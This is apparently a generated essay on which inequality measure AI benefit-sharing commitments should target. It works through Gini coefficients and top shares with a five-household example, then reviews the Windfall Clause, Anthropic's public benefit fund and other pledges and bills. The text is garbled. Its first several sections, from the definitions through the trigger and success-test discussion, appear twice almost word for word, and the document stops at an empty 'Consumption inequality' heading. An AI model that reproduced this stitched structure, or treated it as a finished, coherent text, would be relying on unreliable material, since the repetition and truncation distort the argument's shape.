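# Which inequality measure should AI benefit-sharing commitments target?

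## Consumption, income and wealth, and what it means to target one of them

A benefit-sharing commitment is a pledge, contract or law that passes part of the gains from artificial intelligence to people who do not own AI companies. AI companies, legislators and researchers have proposed many of them, mostly out of concern about ownership. If AI systems take over work that people now do for wages, the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers) will probably rise. Because a fairly small part of the population owns most of the capital, inequality would then rise too, unless some of the money were passed on to others.

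Households differ in how much they consume, how much they receive in a year and how much they own, and a payment that lowers one of these inequalities can leave another unchanged. Suppose a government pays every family $5,000 a year, and a family with no savings spends it all on rent and food. Its income and consumption have both risen by $5,000, but it still owns nothing at the end of the year. Now suppose the government instead gives the family $5,000 of company shares that pay no dividend and cannot be sold for ten years. The family has $5,000 of wealth, but its consumption has not changed. Anyone who drafts a commitment "to reduce inequality" has to decide which of these results they want.

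Most proposals take one of four forms. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes the first, in which an AI company promises, well before it has any serious prospect of enormous profits, to give away part of them if they ever come. A cash dividend, often called universal basic income, is a regular payment to everyone. A share grant, also called universal basic capital, gives people assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, perhaps with limits on selling them. With a public fund, the state holds the assets and either pays the returns to residents, as Alaska does, or spends them on public services, as Norway does. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the last three by how much control over capital they give citizens (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly all the work people do). Cash gives the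 least, a public fund gives more, and shares give the most. They add that a fund that used its votes aggressively could in some ways exercise more control than many small shareholders.

The choice also depends on what the money is for. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, list several purposes for spreading AI profits, including easing the burden of job loss, compensating people for the human work that AI systems learned from, and keeping the gap between countries that lead in AI and countries that lag from widening. Someone who has just lost a salary needs income soon, while compensation for past work could just as well come as shares. A dividend paid only to Americans could lower American inequality on every measure and still widen the gap between countries. Shifa and Ranchhod (2026), in *Handbook on Inequality Measurement for Country Studies*, tell researchers to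 settle "amongst whom, and over what time period" as well as what to measure. The examples below cover the households of one country over one year, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues considered the whole world.

### How the three measures fit together

The definitions here follow the OECD's *Framework for Statistics on the Distribution of Household Income, Consumption and Wealth* (2013), which an expert group wrote so that consumption, income and wealth would add up like a set of household accounts.

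Income is what a household receives at least once a year, plus any other receipts that the payer intends for the household's current consumption. It covers wages, business profits, interest, dividends, rent, pensions and benefits. It leaves out inheritances, big lottery wins and other one-off windfalls. Disposable income is what remains after the household pays taxes and other regular transfers.

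Consumption is the household's use of goods and services over the year, whether it bought them, made them or received them in kind. Living in a house counts as consumption but buying one does not, so measuring consumption requires putting a value on a year of living there. *Inequality in 3-D* (Fisher, Johnson and colleagues 2018) uses six percent of what the house is worth.

Wealth is what a household owns minus what it owes, on a given date. It can be negative.

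Income and consumption are flows, so much per year, and wealth is a stock. Two equations connect them:

saving = disposable income − consumption

change in wealth = saving + capital gains

A capital gain is a rise in the price of something the household already owns. The OECD's full accounts also subtract interest on consumer credit from saving, and count gifts of assets, inheritances and losses from things like fire in the change in wealth, but the two lines above cover most of what matters here.

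Consider a country of five households, with figures in thousands of dollars. Income is after tax, and wealth is at the start of the year.

| Household | Income | Consumption | Saving | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 28 | 2 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 36 | 4 | 150 |
| E | 100 | 56 | 44 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |

Household E has half the income and does 88% of the saving. Over the year, saving raises its wealth from 800 to 844, but its share of the country's wealth rises only from 80% to just over 80%. Capital gains can raise that share much faster. If E's wealth is all in the stock of an AI company and the price rises by 10%, E gains another 80 and ends the year with 924, or about 82% of the total.

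E's income for that year is still 100. The OECD counts the rise in the share price as a change in wealth, not as income, whether or not E sells. Fisher and colleagues count a gain as income only once the owner has sold the asset. Economists who study taxation often use the broader Haig-Simons definition, under which income is consumption plus the whole change in wealth. By that definition E's income was 56 + 124 = 180, and its share of all income was 64% instead of 50%. The difference matters for AI because a founder whose stake doubles in value without paying a dividend becomes far richer, but most official statistics would count none of that gain as income.

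The distinction between income and wealth also applies to the payments themselves. A dividend paid every year is income. The OECD classes a large one-off payment as a capital transfer, which adds directly to wealth, unless the payer intends it to cover current living costs. A gift of shares is also a capital transfer, and only the later dividends on those shares count as income.

Official figures may also measure either market income or disposable income. Market income is what people get from work, business and investments; disposable income subtracts direct taxes and adds cash transfers from the state. In the Netherlands in 2020, the Gini coefficient (explained in the next part; higher is more unequal) was 0.40 for market income and 0.31 for disposable income, according to *Measuring economic inequality*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook. A cash dividend from the government is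 a transfer, so it can only show up in disposable income. The OECD says that statisticians frequently omit free public services from both income and consumption because it is hard to say who received how much, even though poorer people normally get more of them in proportion to their income. A public fund that spent all its returns on clinics and schools could therefore do the poor a lot of good and barely change the published figures.

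### The Gini coefficient and top shares

To summarise a whole distribution in one number, economists mostly use the Gini coefficient. Pick two households at random and look at the gap between their incomes. The Gini is the average gap you would find if you did this over and over, divided by twice the average income. Shifa and Ranchhod write it as

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|y_i - y_j|}{2N^2\mu}$$

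where $y_i$ is the income of household $i$, $N$ is the number of households and $\mu$ is their average income. The same formula works for consumption or wealth.

The five households in the table form ten pairs. The income gaps between A and the others are 10, 20, 30 and 90. B's gaps with C, D and E are 10, 20 and 80, C's gaps with D and E are 10 and 70, and the gap between D and E is 60. These add up to 400. The formula counts each pair twice (A with B, then B with A), which makes 800. The average income is 40, so the bottom of the fraction is 2 × 25 × 40 = 2,000, and the Gini is 800 / 2,000 = 0.40.

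A top share is a simpler measure, the percentage of the total that goes to, or belongs to, the richest group. With five households, the top 20% is household E.

| Measure | Gini | Richest household's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption | 0.29 | 37% |
| Income | 0.40 | 50% |
| Wealth | 0.70 | 80% |

The same ordering is usual in real data. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality* explains that consumption is typically more equal than income because people can draw on savings or borrow in a bad year.

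CORE Econ averages the gaps only over pairs of different people, while Shifa and Ranchhod's formula also includes each household's gap of zero with itself. On CORE Econ's method the five incomes have a Gini of 0.50. The two methods give almost the same result for millions of households, but with five households the highest value Shifa and Ranchhod's formula can reach is 0.80, so a wealth Gini of 0.70 is close to one household owning everything. Some households also have debts larger than their assets, and this negative wealth can push the Gini above 1. According to Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023), researchers typically drop the negative values or set them to zero.

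The Gini does not show where in the distribution the inequality lies. IZA World of Labor gives the example of an economy in which half the people have nothing and the other half share everything equally, and another in which a quarter of the people have three-quarters of the income and the rest share what is left. Both have a Gini of 0.5, but the poorest people have nothing in the first and some income in the second. The Gini is also more sensitive to changes around the middle than at the two ends. Our World in Data compares it with the income share of the top 1% in several countries and finds that the top share can change a lot while the Gini changes modestly. If the gains from AI go mostly to a few thousand shareholders, the Gini would be a poor way to detect it.

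A top share has the opposite fault, since it reflects the combined total of everyone outside the top group but not how that total is divided among them. If 10 is transferred from household D to household A in the example, the incomes become 20, 20, 30, 30 and 100. The Gini falls from 0.40 to 0.34, but E's share stays at 50%.

Published top shares also depend on how the statistician ranked people. The top 1% of American households held 31.7% of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to Federal Reserve figures in Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). CBS News reported that the top 10% accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in the second quarter of that year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers a group ten times as large, ranked by income. It measures the spending of the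 highest earners, who are not exactly the highest spenders.

Both the Gini and the top share are relative measures. If AI doubled every income in the table, the Gini would stay at 0.40 and E's share at 50%, while the gap between A and E would grow from 90 to 180. Shifa and Ranchhod prefer relative measures for the sensible reason that an inequality figure should not change when you switch from dollars to cents. Someone who thinks large absolute gaps are themselves the problem, for instance because money buys influence, might find relative measures inadequate.

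### Trigger, recipient rule and success test

A commitment can use a measure in three places: the trigger that starts or raises payments, the recipient rule that decides who gets paid and how much, and the success test that people later use to judge whether the commitment worked. "Targeting" income or wealth inequality could refer to any of these, and I suspect that some people who disagree about the right target are thinking of different ones.

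## Consumption, income and wealth, and what it means to target one of them

A benefit-sharing commitment is a pledge, contract or law that passes part of the gains from artificial intelligence to people who do not own AI companies. AI companies, legislators and researchers have proposed many of them, mostly out of concern about ownership. If AI systems take over work that people now do for wages, the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers) will probably rise. Because a fairly small part of the population owns most of the capital, inequality would then rise too, unless something passes the money on.

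Households differ in consumption, annual income and wealth, and a payment that reduces inequality in one of these can leave inequality in another unchanged. Suppose a government pays every family $5,000 a year, and a family with no savings spends it all on rent and food. Its income and consumption both rise by $5,000, but it still owns nothing at the end of the year. If the government instead gave the family $5,000 of company shares that paid no dividend and could not be sold for ten years, the family's wealth would rise by $5,000, but its consumption would not change. Anyone who drafts a commitment "to reduce inequality" has to decide which of these results they want.

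Most proposals take one of four forms. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes the first, in which an AI company promises, well before it has any serious prospect of enormous profits, to give away part of them if they come. A cash dividend is a regular payment to everyone, often called universal basic income. A share grant, also called universal basic capital, gives people assets such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, perhaps with limits on selling them. With a public fund, the state holds the assets and either pays the returns to residents, as Alaska does, or spends them on public services, as Norway does. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank cash, public funds and share grants by how much control over capital they give citizens (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly all the work people do).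 Cash gives the least and shares the most, though they add that a fund that used its votes aggressively could in some ways be more effective than scattered small shareholders.

The choice also depends on what the money is for. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) list several purposes for spreading AI profits, including easing the burden of job loss, compensating people for the human work that AI systems learned from, and keeping the gap between countries that lead in AI and countries that lag from widening. Someone who has just lost a salary needs income soon, but compensation for past work could just as well come as shares. A dividend that went only to Americans could lower American inequality on every measure while widening the gap between countries. In *Handbook on Inequality Measurement for Country Studies*, Shifa and Ranchhod (2026) tell researchers to settle "amongst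 whom, and over what time period" as well as what to measure. The examples below cover the households of one country over one year, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues were concerned with the whole world.

### How the three measures fit together

The definitions here follow the *Framework for Statistics on the Distribution of Household Income, Consumption and Wealth* (2013) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. An OECD expert group wrote it so that the three measures would add up like a set of household accounts.

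Income is what a household receives at least once a year, plus any other receipts that the payer intends for the household's current consumption. It includes wages, business profits, interest, dividends, rent, pensions and benefits, but not inheritances, large lottery wins or similar one-off windfalls. Disposable income is what remains after the household pays taxes and other regular transfers.

Consumption is a household's use of goods and services over a year, whether it bought them, made them or received them in kind. Living in a house counts as consumption but buying one does not, so measuring a homeowner's consumption requires an estimate of what a year of living there is worth. *Inequality in 3-D* (Fisher, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) uses six percent of the house's value.

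Wealth is what a household owns minus what it owes, on a given date. It can be negative.

Income and consumption are flows, so much per year, and wealth is a stock. Two equations connect them:

saving = disposable income − consumption

change in wealth = saving + capital gains

A capital gain is a rise in the price of something the household already owns. The OECD's full accounts also subtract interest on consumer credit from saving, and include gifts of assets, inheritances and losses from things like fire in the change in wealth, but the two lines above cover most of what matters here. Fisher and colleagues use them to show that if households start out identical and the income of one doubles, that household must consume more or save more, so inequality of consumption or of wealth must rise, though not necessarily both.

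This example uses a hypothetical country of five households. Figures are in thousands of dollars, income is after tax, and wealth is measured at the start of the year.

| Household | Income | Consumption | Saving | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 28 | 2 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 36 | 4 | 150 |
| E | 100 | 56 | 44 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |

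Household E has half the income and does 88% of the saving. Over the year, its saving raises its wealth from 800 to 844, but its share of the country's wealth rises only from 80% to just over 80%. Capital gains can raise that share much faster. If E's wealth is all in the stock of an AI company and the price rises by 10%, E gains another 80 and ends the year with 924, or about 82% of the total.

E's income for that year is still 100. The OECD treats the rise in the share price as a change in wealth, not income, whether or not E sells. Fisher and colleagues count a gain as income only once the owner has sold the asset. Economists who study taxation often use a broader definition, Haig–Simons income, which is consumption plus the whole change in wealth. By that definition E's income is 56 + 124 = 180, and its share of all income is 64% instead of 50%. The difference matters a good deal for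 AI because a founder whose stake doubles in value without paying a dividend becomes far richer but has no extra income under the OECD's definition.

The distinction between income and wealth also applies to the payments themselves. An annual dividend is income. The OECD classes a large one-off payment as a capital transfer, which adds directly to wealth, unless the payer intends it to cover current living costs. A gift of shares is also a capital transfer, and only the later dividends on those shares count as income.

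Official figures also measure income in more than one way. Market income comes from work, business and investments, while disposable income subtracts direct taxes and adds cash transfers from the state. In the Netherlands in 2020, the Gini coefficient, which is higher where inequality is higher, was 0.40 for market income and 0.31 for disposable income, according to *Measuring economic inequality*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook. A cash dividend from the government is a transfer, so it counts only towards disposable income. Statisticians frequently omit free public services from both income and consumption, the OECD says, because it is hard to work out who received how much, even though poorer people normally get more of them in proportion to their income. A public fund that spent all its returns on clinics and schools could therefore do the poor a lot of good and barely change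 the published figures.

### The Gini coefficient and top shares

To summarise a whole distribution in one number, economists mostly use the Gini coefficient. Pick two households at random and look at the gap between their incomes. The Gini is the average gap you would find if you did this over and over, divided by twice the average income. Shifa and Ranchhod write it as

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|y_i - y_j|}{2N^2\mu}$$

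where $y_i$ is the income of household $i$, $N$ is the number of households and $\mu$ is their average income. The same formula works for consumption or wealth.

The households in the table form ten pairs. The income gaps between A and the others are 10, 20, 30 and 90. B's gaps with C, D and E are 10, 20 and 80, C's with D and E are 10 and 70, and the gap between D and E is 60. These add up to 400. The formula counts each pair twice (A with B, then B with A), which makes 800. The average income is 40, so the bottom of the fraction is 2 × 25 × 40 = 2,000, and the Gini is 800 / 2,000 = 0.40.

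A top share is simpler. It is the percentage of the total that the richest group receives or owns. With five households, the top 20% is household E.

| Measure | Gini | Richest household's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption | 0.29 | 37% |
| Income | 0.40 | 50% |
| Wealth | 0.70 | 80% |

Real data usually show the same ordering. Consumption is typically more equal than income because people can draw on savings or borrow in a bad year, as IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality* explains.

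CORE Econ averages the gaps only over pairs of different people, while Shifa and Ranchhod's formula also includes each household's gap of zero with itself. By CORE Econ's method, the five incomes have a Gini of 0.50. The two methods give almost the same result with millions of households, but with five, Shifa and Ranchhod's formula cannot exceed 0.80, so a wealth Gini of 0.70 is already close to one household owning everything. Some households also have debts larger than their assets, and this negative wealth can push the Gini above 1. Researchers typically drop the negative values or set them to zero, according to Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023).

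The Gini coefficient does not show where in the distribution the inequality lies. IZA World of Labor compares two economies that both have a Gini of 0.5. In one, half the people have nothing and the other half share everything equally. In the other, a quarter of the people have three-quarters of the income and the rest share what is left. Few people would be indifferent between being poor in the first and being poor in the second. The Gini is also more sensitive to changes around the middle of the distribution than at the two ends. Our World in Data compares it with the income share of the top 1% in several countries and finds that the top share can change a lot while the Gini changes only modestly. If the gains from AI go mostly to a few thousand shareholders, the Gini would be a poor way to detect it.

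A top share has the opposite fault, since it reflects nothing about people outside the top group except their combined total. If household D in the example gives 10 to A, the incomes become 20, 20, 30, 30 and 100. The Gini falls from 0.40 to 0.34, but E's share stays at 50%.

How people are ranked also matters. The top 1% of American households held 31.7% of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to Federal Reserve figures in Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). CBS News reported that the top 10% of income earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in the second quarter of that year. These shares are not directly comparable, because the spending figure covers a group ten times as large. It also ranks people by income, and the highest earners are not exactly the highest spenders.

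Both the Gini and the top share are relative measures. If AI doubled every income in the table, the Gini would stay at 0.40 and E's share at 50%, while the gap between A and E would grow from 90 to 180. Shifa and Ranchhod prefer relative measures for the sensible reason that an inequality figure should not change with the units of measurement. Someone who thinks large absolute gaps are themselves the problem, for instance because money buys influence, might find relative measures inadequate.

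### Trigger, recipient rule and success test

A commitment can use a measure in three places: the trigger, which is the measured condition that starts or raises payments; the recipient rule, which sets who receives money and how much; and the success test, which people later use to judge whether the commitment worked. "Targeting" income or wealth inequality could refer to any of these, so people who disagree about the right target may be thinking of different places.

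Suppose a legislature passes a law with the following terms. When the capital share goes above 45%, the government taxes AI companies and sends the proceeds to households with incomes under $40,000. After ten years a commission checks whether the top 1%'s share of wealth has fallen. The trigger here is the capital share, the recipient rule uses income and the success test uses wealth. Officials could carry out this law to the letter and still see it fail its test, because households on low incomes will spend most of the money and own little more at the end than they did at the start. (The tax might pull down the price of AI shares, and with it the wealth of their owners, but that would be a side effect.)

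A commitment can sometimes reasonably use one measure for its trigger and another to test its success. The trigger has to be something that a company and its auditors can establish without dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues include a similar requirement in their criteria for a windfall clause, which say it should be easy to determine whether a company has met its obligations. The success test can be done later, once household survey data are available.

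The choice of measure changes which households a recipient rule treats as rich. The five-household country doesn't show this, because E is at the top of every column. But a real retired couple may have a valuable house and a small pension, and a young couple may spend more than they earn and own nothing. Fisher and colleagues found that, of American households in the top 5% by income in 2016, 44% were also in the top 5% by both consumption and wealth. The consumption data are the least certain, because the survey they used covers only about 40% of household consumption and they estimated the rest from a different survey. Still, a rule that excludes the top 5% by income will clearly exclude different people from a rule that uses wealth.

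Fisher and colleagues conclude that nobody should have to choose between consumption, income and wealth, because all three matter to how well off a household is. That is a sound way to describe households, but it is less help to someone drafting a contract, who has to specify a number that triggers payments and a rule for whom to pay. The drafter can still use more than one measure.

In the original windfall clause, the payment formula, the recipient rule and the aim are only loosely connected. O'Keefe and colleagues tie the payments to a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, with nothing due below 0.1%. This share does not measure inequality. They leave the recipient rule to later work, asking mainly that whoever distributes the money do so effectively, accountably, and in a way that both the public and the companies can accept. In their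 passage on "income inequality", they first raise the worry that automation will increase *wealth* inequality, then argue from the capital share, the share of income that goes to shareholders rather than workers. This does little harm in a short first sketch, but it would start to matter once somebody had to check whether the clause had worked.

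## What existing pledges and bills measure

Like the windfall clause, most later pledges and proposals from AI companies, executives and legislators base payments on a company's profits, value or share price, even when their backers cite inequality as a reason. The nearest thing to an exception is a proposal in a 2026 OpenAI policy paper to start payments when labour-market figures get bad enough.

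### Profits as a share of world output

A longer 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues, with the same title as the short paper, adds an illustrative schedule of rates to their clause. The rates work like income tax brackets and apply to a company's yearly profits before income tax.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Part of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
| --- | --- |
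| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

In the worked example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). It gives nothing from the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of gross world product. It gives 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit. If ten billion people shared that equally, each would get about $49 a year.

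In 2018 Apple's profit equaled about 0.06% of gross world product, and Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only firm above 0.1%. Several technology companies have since passed that level. World output is now very roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at about $120 billion in annual profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made roughly $158 billion before tax in 2025 and would owe about $0.4 billion. The 20% rate would start at about $1.2 trillion, far above what any company earns.

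The schedule does not depend on who owns the company. Two companies with equal profits would owe the same amount, even if pension funds for millions of workers owned one and three founders owned the other. The founder-owned company would add far more to wealth inequality.

In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons to object to extreme inequality, and the reasons point to different measures. One is that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which is an argument about income or, more exactly, about what people can afford to consume. Another is that a small group of AI shareholders could gain disproportionate influence over society, perhaps for a long time, which is mostly a concern about wealth. They also mention civil unrest, which could follow from inequality in income, consumption or wealth. They do not say which of these inequalities the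 clause should reduce.

The closest thing to a success test in *The Windfall Clause* is its adequacy criterion, under which the payment should be proportionate to the problems that motivate the clause. The report treats its illustrative schedule as adequate because the schedule would probably raise a lot of money for humanitarian purposes. Applied this way, the criterion tests only revenue, so a company could meet it in a year when every measure of inequality got worse.

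The company would pay a separate body, the distributor, which would pass the money on. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest spending it on retraining, and on a kind of "unemployability insurance" for people who have lost their jobs to AI. The distributor could spend it in any country, which they consider one of the clause's main advantages over a tax, since governments spend taxes mostly on their own citizens.

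### Anthropic's fund and the share price

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) on October 18, a month before its stock began trading. In it, the company promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board could add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

The transfer of the 5% still needed stockholder approval in October. The company's final prospectus of November 19 records the transfer as complete, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report, so the stockholders presumably approved it. The fund received 846,840,960 Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, gives Class N the same rights as the company's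 ordinary Class A shares, except that Class N has no votes unless the law requires them and generally converts to Class A when its holder sells to an outsider. The fund therefore has a claim on profits but generally cannot vote on how the company is run.

The 5% figure depends on which shares count. It is a share of the fully diluted total at the end of June, which includes the shares that would exist if holders converted all their notes and similar instruments. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post on the prospectus, puts the fund's holding at 6.5% of all stock, probably because it leaves out shares that do not exist yet.

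The prospectus also makes the rule for further contributions much more precise than the October announcement did. According to 日本時事新聞, the first milestone is a share price of $124.50, which is 50% above the offering price. Each later milestone is 50% above the previous one, so the second is $186.75 and the third is about $280. The closing price must be above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average close over the ten trading days just before the contribution must also be above it. The board then decides each time whether to contribute, up to a limit of 2% of the outstanding shares, counting warrants and similar instruments.

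Because the milestones compound, a tenfold rise in the price to $830 would pass five of them, and the board could add up to 10% of the shares. A reader of the October announcement might have expected a step for every 50% of the original baseline, which would have made 18 steps and allowed up to 36%.

A share-price milestone is at least related to wealth inequality, since a rise in the price makes Anthropic's shareholders richer. But the contributions are small beside the gains. At the June share count of about 16.9 billion, a rise in the price to $124.50 would increase the company's value by about $700 billion. The fund's existing shares would gain $35 billion of that, and a full 2% contribution would add about $42 billion. The fund would thus receive at most 11% of the increase, and private shareholders would keep the rest. Wealth inequality would probably still rise, but by slightly less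 than it otherwise would have.

The transfer itself has not made anyone outside the company richer either. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the $70 billion becomes part of someone else's wealth only when the fund gives shares away or sells them and donates the money. The fund cannot rely on dividends, because Anthropic does not expect to pay any "in the foreseeable future", as Vonk quotes from the prospectus.

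Who will get the money is undecided. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI makes insecure. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) similarly lists nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact. A cash payment to laid-off workers would raise their income, while a grant to a medical charity might save many lives without changing the distribution of income.

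The board decides on the fund's distributions until it approves a governance structure. Four managers then take over: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, their fellow co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The company says it will publish details over the coming months. It has also promised that none of the fund's Anthropic equity will go towards lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad. The promise does not cover what the company or its founders spend on politics from other money.

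Anthropic says that about a fifth of its shares will go to the public benefit in total. Two other promises account for the part above 5%. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. The company also matches employees' pledges with extra Class N shares. About half of its employees take part, and the matching cost the company $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Here too the amount depends on the share price, and individual donors choose the recipients.

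If Anthropic had signed the windfall clause instead, it would owe nothing for 2026 so far. Vonk reports that the company had a net loss of $104 billion over the first nine months. Of that, $94.3 billion was an accounting entry, made because convertible notes and similar instruments rose in value along with the company. The rise in value that could trigger a contribution to the fund therefore lowered the profits that the windfall clause would count. Anyone who proposes "company size" as a trigger has to choose between valuation and profit, which can move in opposite directions.

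### Public stakes, dividends and gifts of shares

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund, which has not been enacted, in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The government would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and privately held land at 2.5% of its value, payable in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive an annual distribution of both cash and shares. Altman estimated that within a decade each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year.

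Altman's reasoning draws on wealth, income and consumption. He wrote that progressive income taxes had not dealt with inequality well and would do worse in future, so the government should tax capital and hand out ownership, which is a case for targeting wealth. But the $13,500 is an annual payment, partly in cash, which makes it a form of income. He also appealed to consumption, arguing that the money would buy far more than it does now because AI would make goods and services cheaper. The size of the payment depends on the market value of companies and land, not on any of these three measures, so a stock market crash would cut everyone's payment just when many of them might be losing their jobs.

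Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (2026), which Congress has not enacted, would go further and put a 50% stake in AI companies into a public fund, with voting shares and a dividend for the public. Because the stake is a fixed fraction, the fund's value would rise and fall with the value of the companies. Vonk, citing a press calculation, values Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion. Half of a company that size is $750 billion, or about $2,200 for each American. The dividend is harder to predict. A company that reinvests everything pays its shareholders nothing, so the fund would have to sell some of its stake, use its votes to demand a payout, or delay the dividend. A bill that promised a fixed dividend could therefore sound similar to one that promised a fixed stake, yet the amount a family received could differ by thousands of dollars a year.

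OpenAI's position combines a charity with a set of policy ideas. When the company restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%, then worth some $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Anthropic's trigger also depends on its share price, but is much less distant. The foundation's first big commitment, of $25 billion, was to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI. Because the foundation makes grants for causes and does not send payments to households, no measure of household inequality would be a fair test of its grants. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

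*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, an OpenAI discussion paper of April 2026, suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It also suggests a package of temporary benefits for workers, which would start automatically when measures of job displacement passed preset thresholds and stop once conditions had recovered. Because these benefits would depend on what happens to workers rather than to companies, they would respond even if AI took people's jobs without making any single company much money. But measures of job displacement do not measure inequality. Unemployment could rise sharply among well-paid programmers and lawyers, for example, and wages would become more equal for a while.

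The simplest pledge came from Elon Musk. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that he promised to give one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, "to every kid in America" in 2027. The trigger is a date, and age determines who receives a share, so a billionaire's child would get as much as a child whose family owns nothing. Equal grants reduce relative wealth inequality among the children, because one share is a large proportional gain for a child with nothing, but the effect is tiny unless the share is worth a great deal.

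### Why a company would rather track its own size

One defence of these formulas is that company size is a good proxy for inequality if a few AI companies capture most of the gains. Their profits and share prices would then rise along with their owners' wealth, so a drafter would lose little by using the simpler figure. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to favour a few dominant firms, because large companies can spread their costs and reuse data from one field in another. But they also say that economists are far from agreeing on how concentrated the industry will become, and that AI might instead produce many separate monopolies, one per industry, in which case the proxy would fail. Under each formula, there are cases in which inequality rises without triggering any further payment.

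| Commitment | What sets the amount | Inequality rises but the payment does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall clause | One company's profits as a share of world output | Ten companies with the same few owners each earn 0.09% of world output |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's share price, then the board's decision | The gains go to a rival's shareholders, or the board declines to add shares |
| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | OpenAI's share price after 15 years | The price rises ninefold |
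| American Equity Fund | Market value of large companies and land | Wages fall while share and land prices stand still |

Companies have good reasons to accept these gaps. One is that audited profit figures and closing share prices are hard to dispute.

The expected cost at signing probably matters more. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 that has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion case by 2060, after which it would owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. They put the expected cost in today's money at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The flat 10% discount rate they mention gives about $1.1 billion, which is still cheap for such a company. Their legal argument also relies on the low expected cost, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors could expect when they made it. A promise that will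 probably never cost much is therefore easy to defend. They compare it with stock options, which are cheap when a company grants them and occasionally worth billions later.

An inequality trigger would lose this advantage. The richest 1% of American households already hold nearly a third of the country's wealth, so a company that had promised to pay whenever their share exceeded 30% would owe money immediately, even if it was making a loss. If it chose a threshold of 40% instead, a tax cut or a boom in other companies' stock might push the top share to that level, and the directors would have to explain to shareholders why the company was paying for it.

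Formulas based on size are also familiar. 日本時事新聞 notes that Anthropic compares its milestones with pay packages that give technology executives more shares as the company's value rises. A board that has approved such a package needs little new expertise to approve a pledge with similar milestones. Existing shareholders are also less likely to object, because each later contribution comes after a long rise in the share price has made them much richer.

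Reputation is another reason for companies to pledge an amount rather than a reduction in inequality. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, places the pledge just before a record stock market listing and at a time of increasingly negative public reactions to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues had already recommended their clause to companies partly because it could win over customers, make governments less inclined to tax or seize the company, and help with hiring. They cite one study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. For all these purposes, a company needs a gift that people can see and put a number on, such as $70 billion of shares. If it promised to lower the Gini coefficient instead, it couldn't control the result, and a missed target would look like a broken promise even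 if the company had paid everything it owed.

These reasons make sense for the company, but they do not show that the public should track size. DeVaan, who has studied the donations of the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies cannot be left to define "what their altruistic mandate is" and that the public has to decide it. A simple trigger would still allow this, since a legislature or an independent body could choose the recipients and state in advance which inequality the payments should reduce.

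## Consumption inequality

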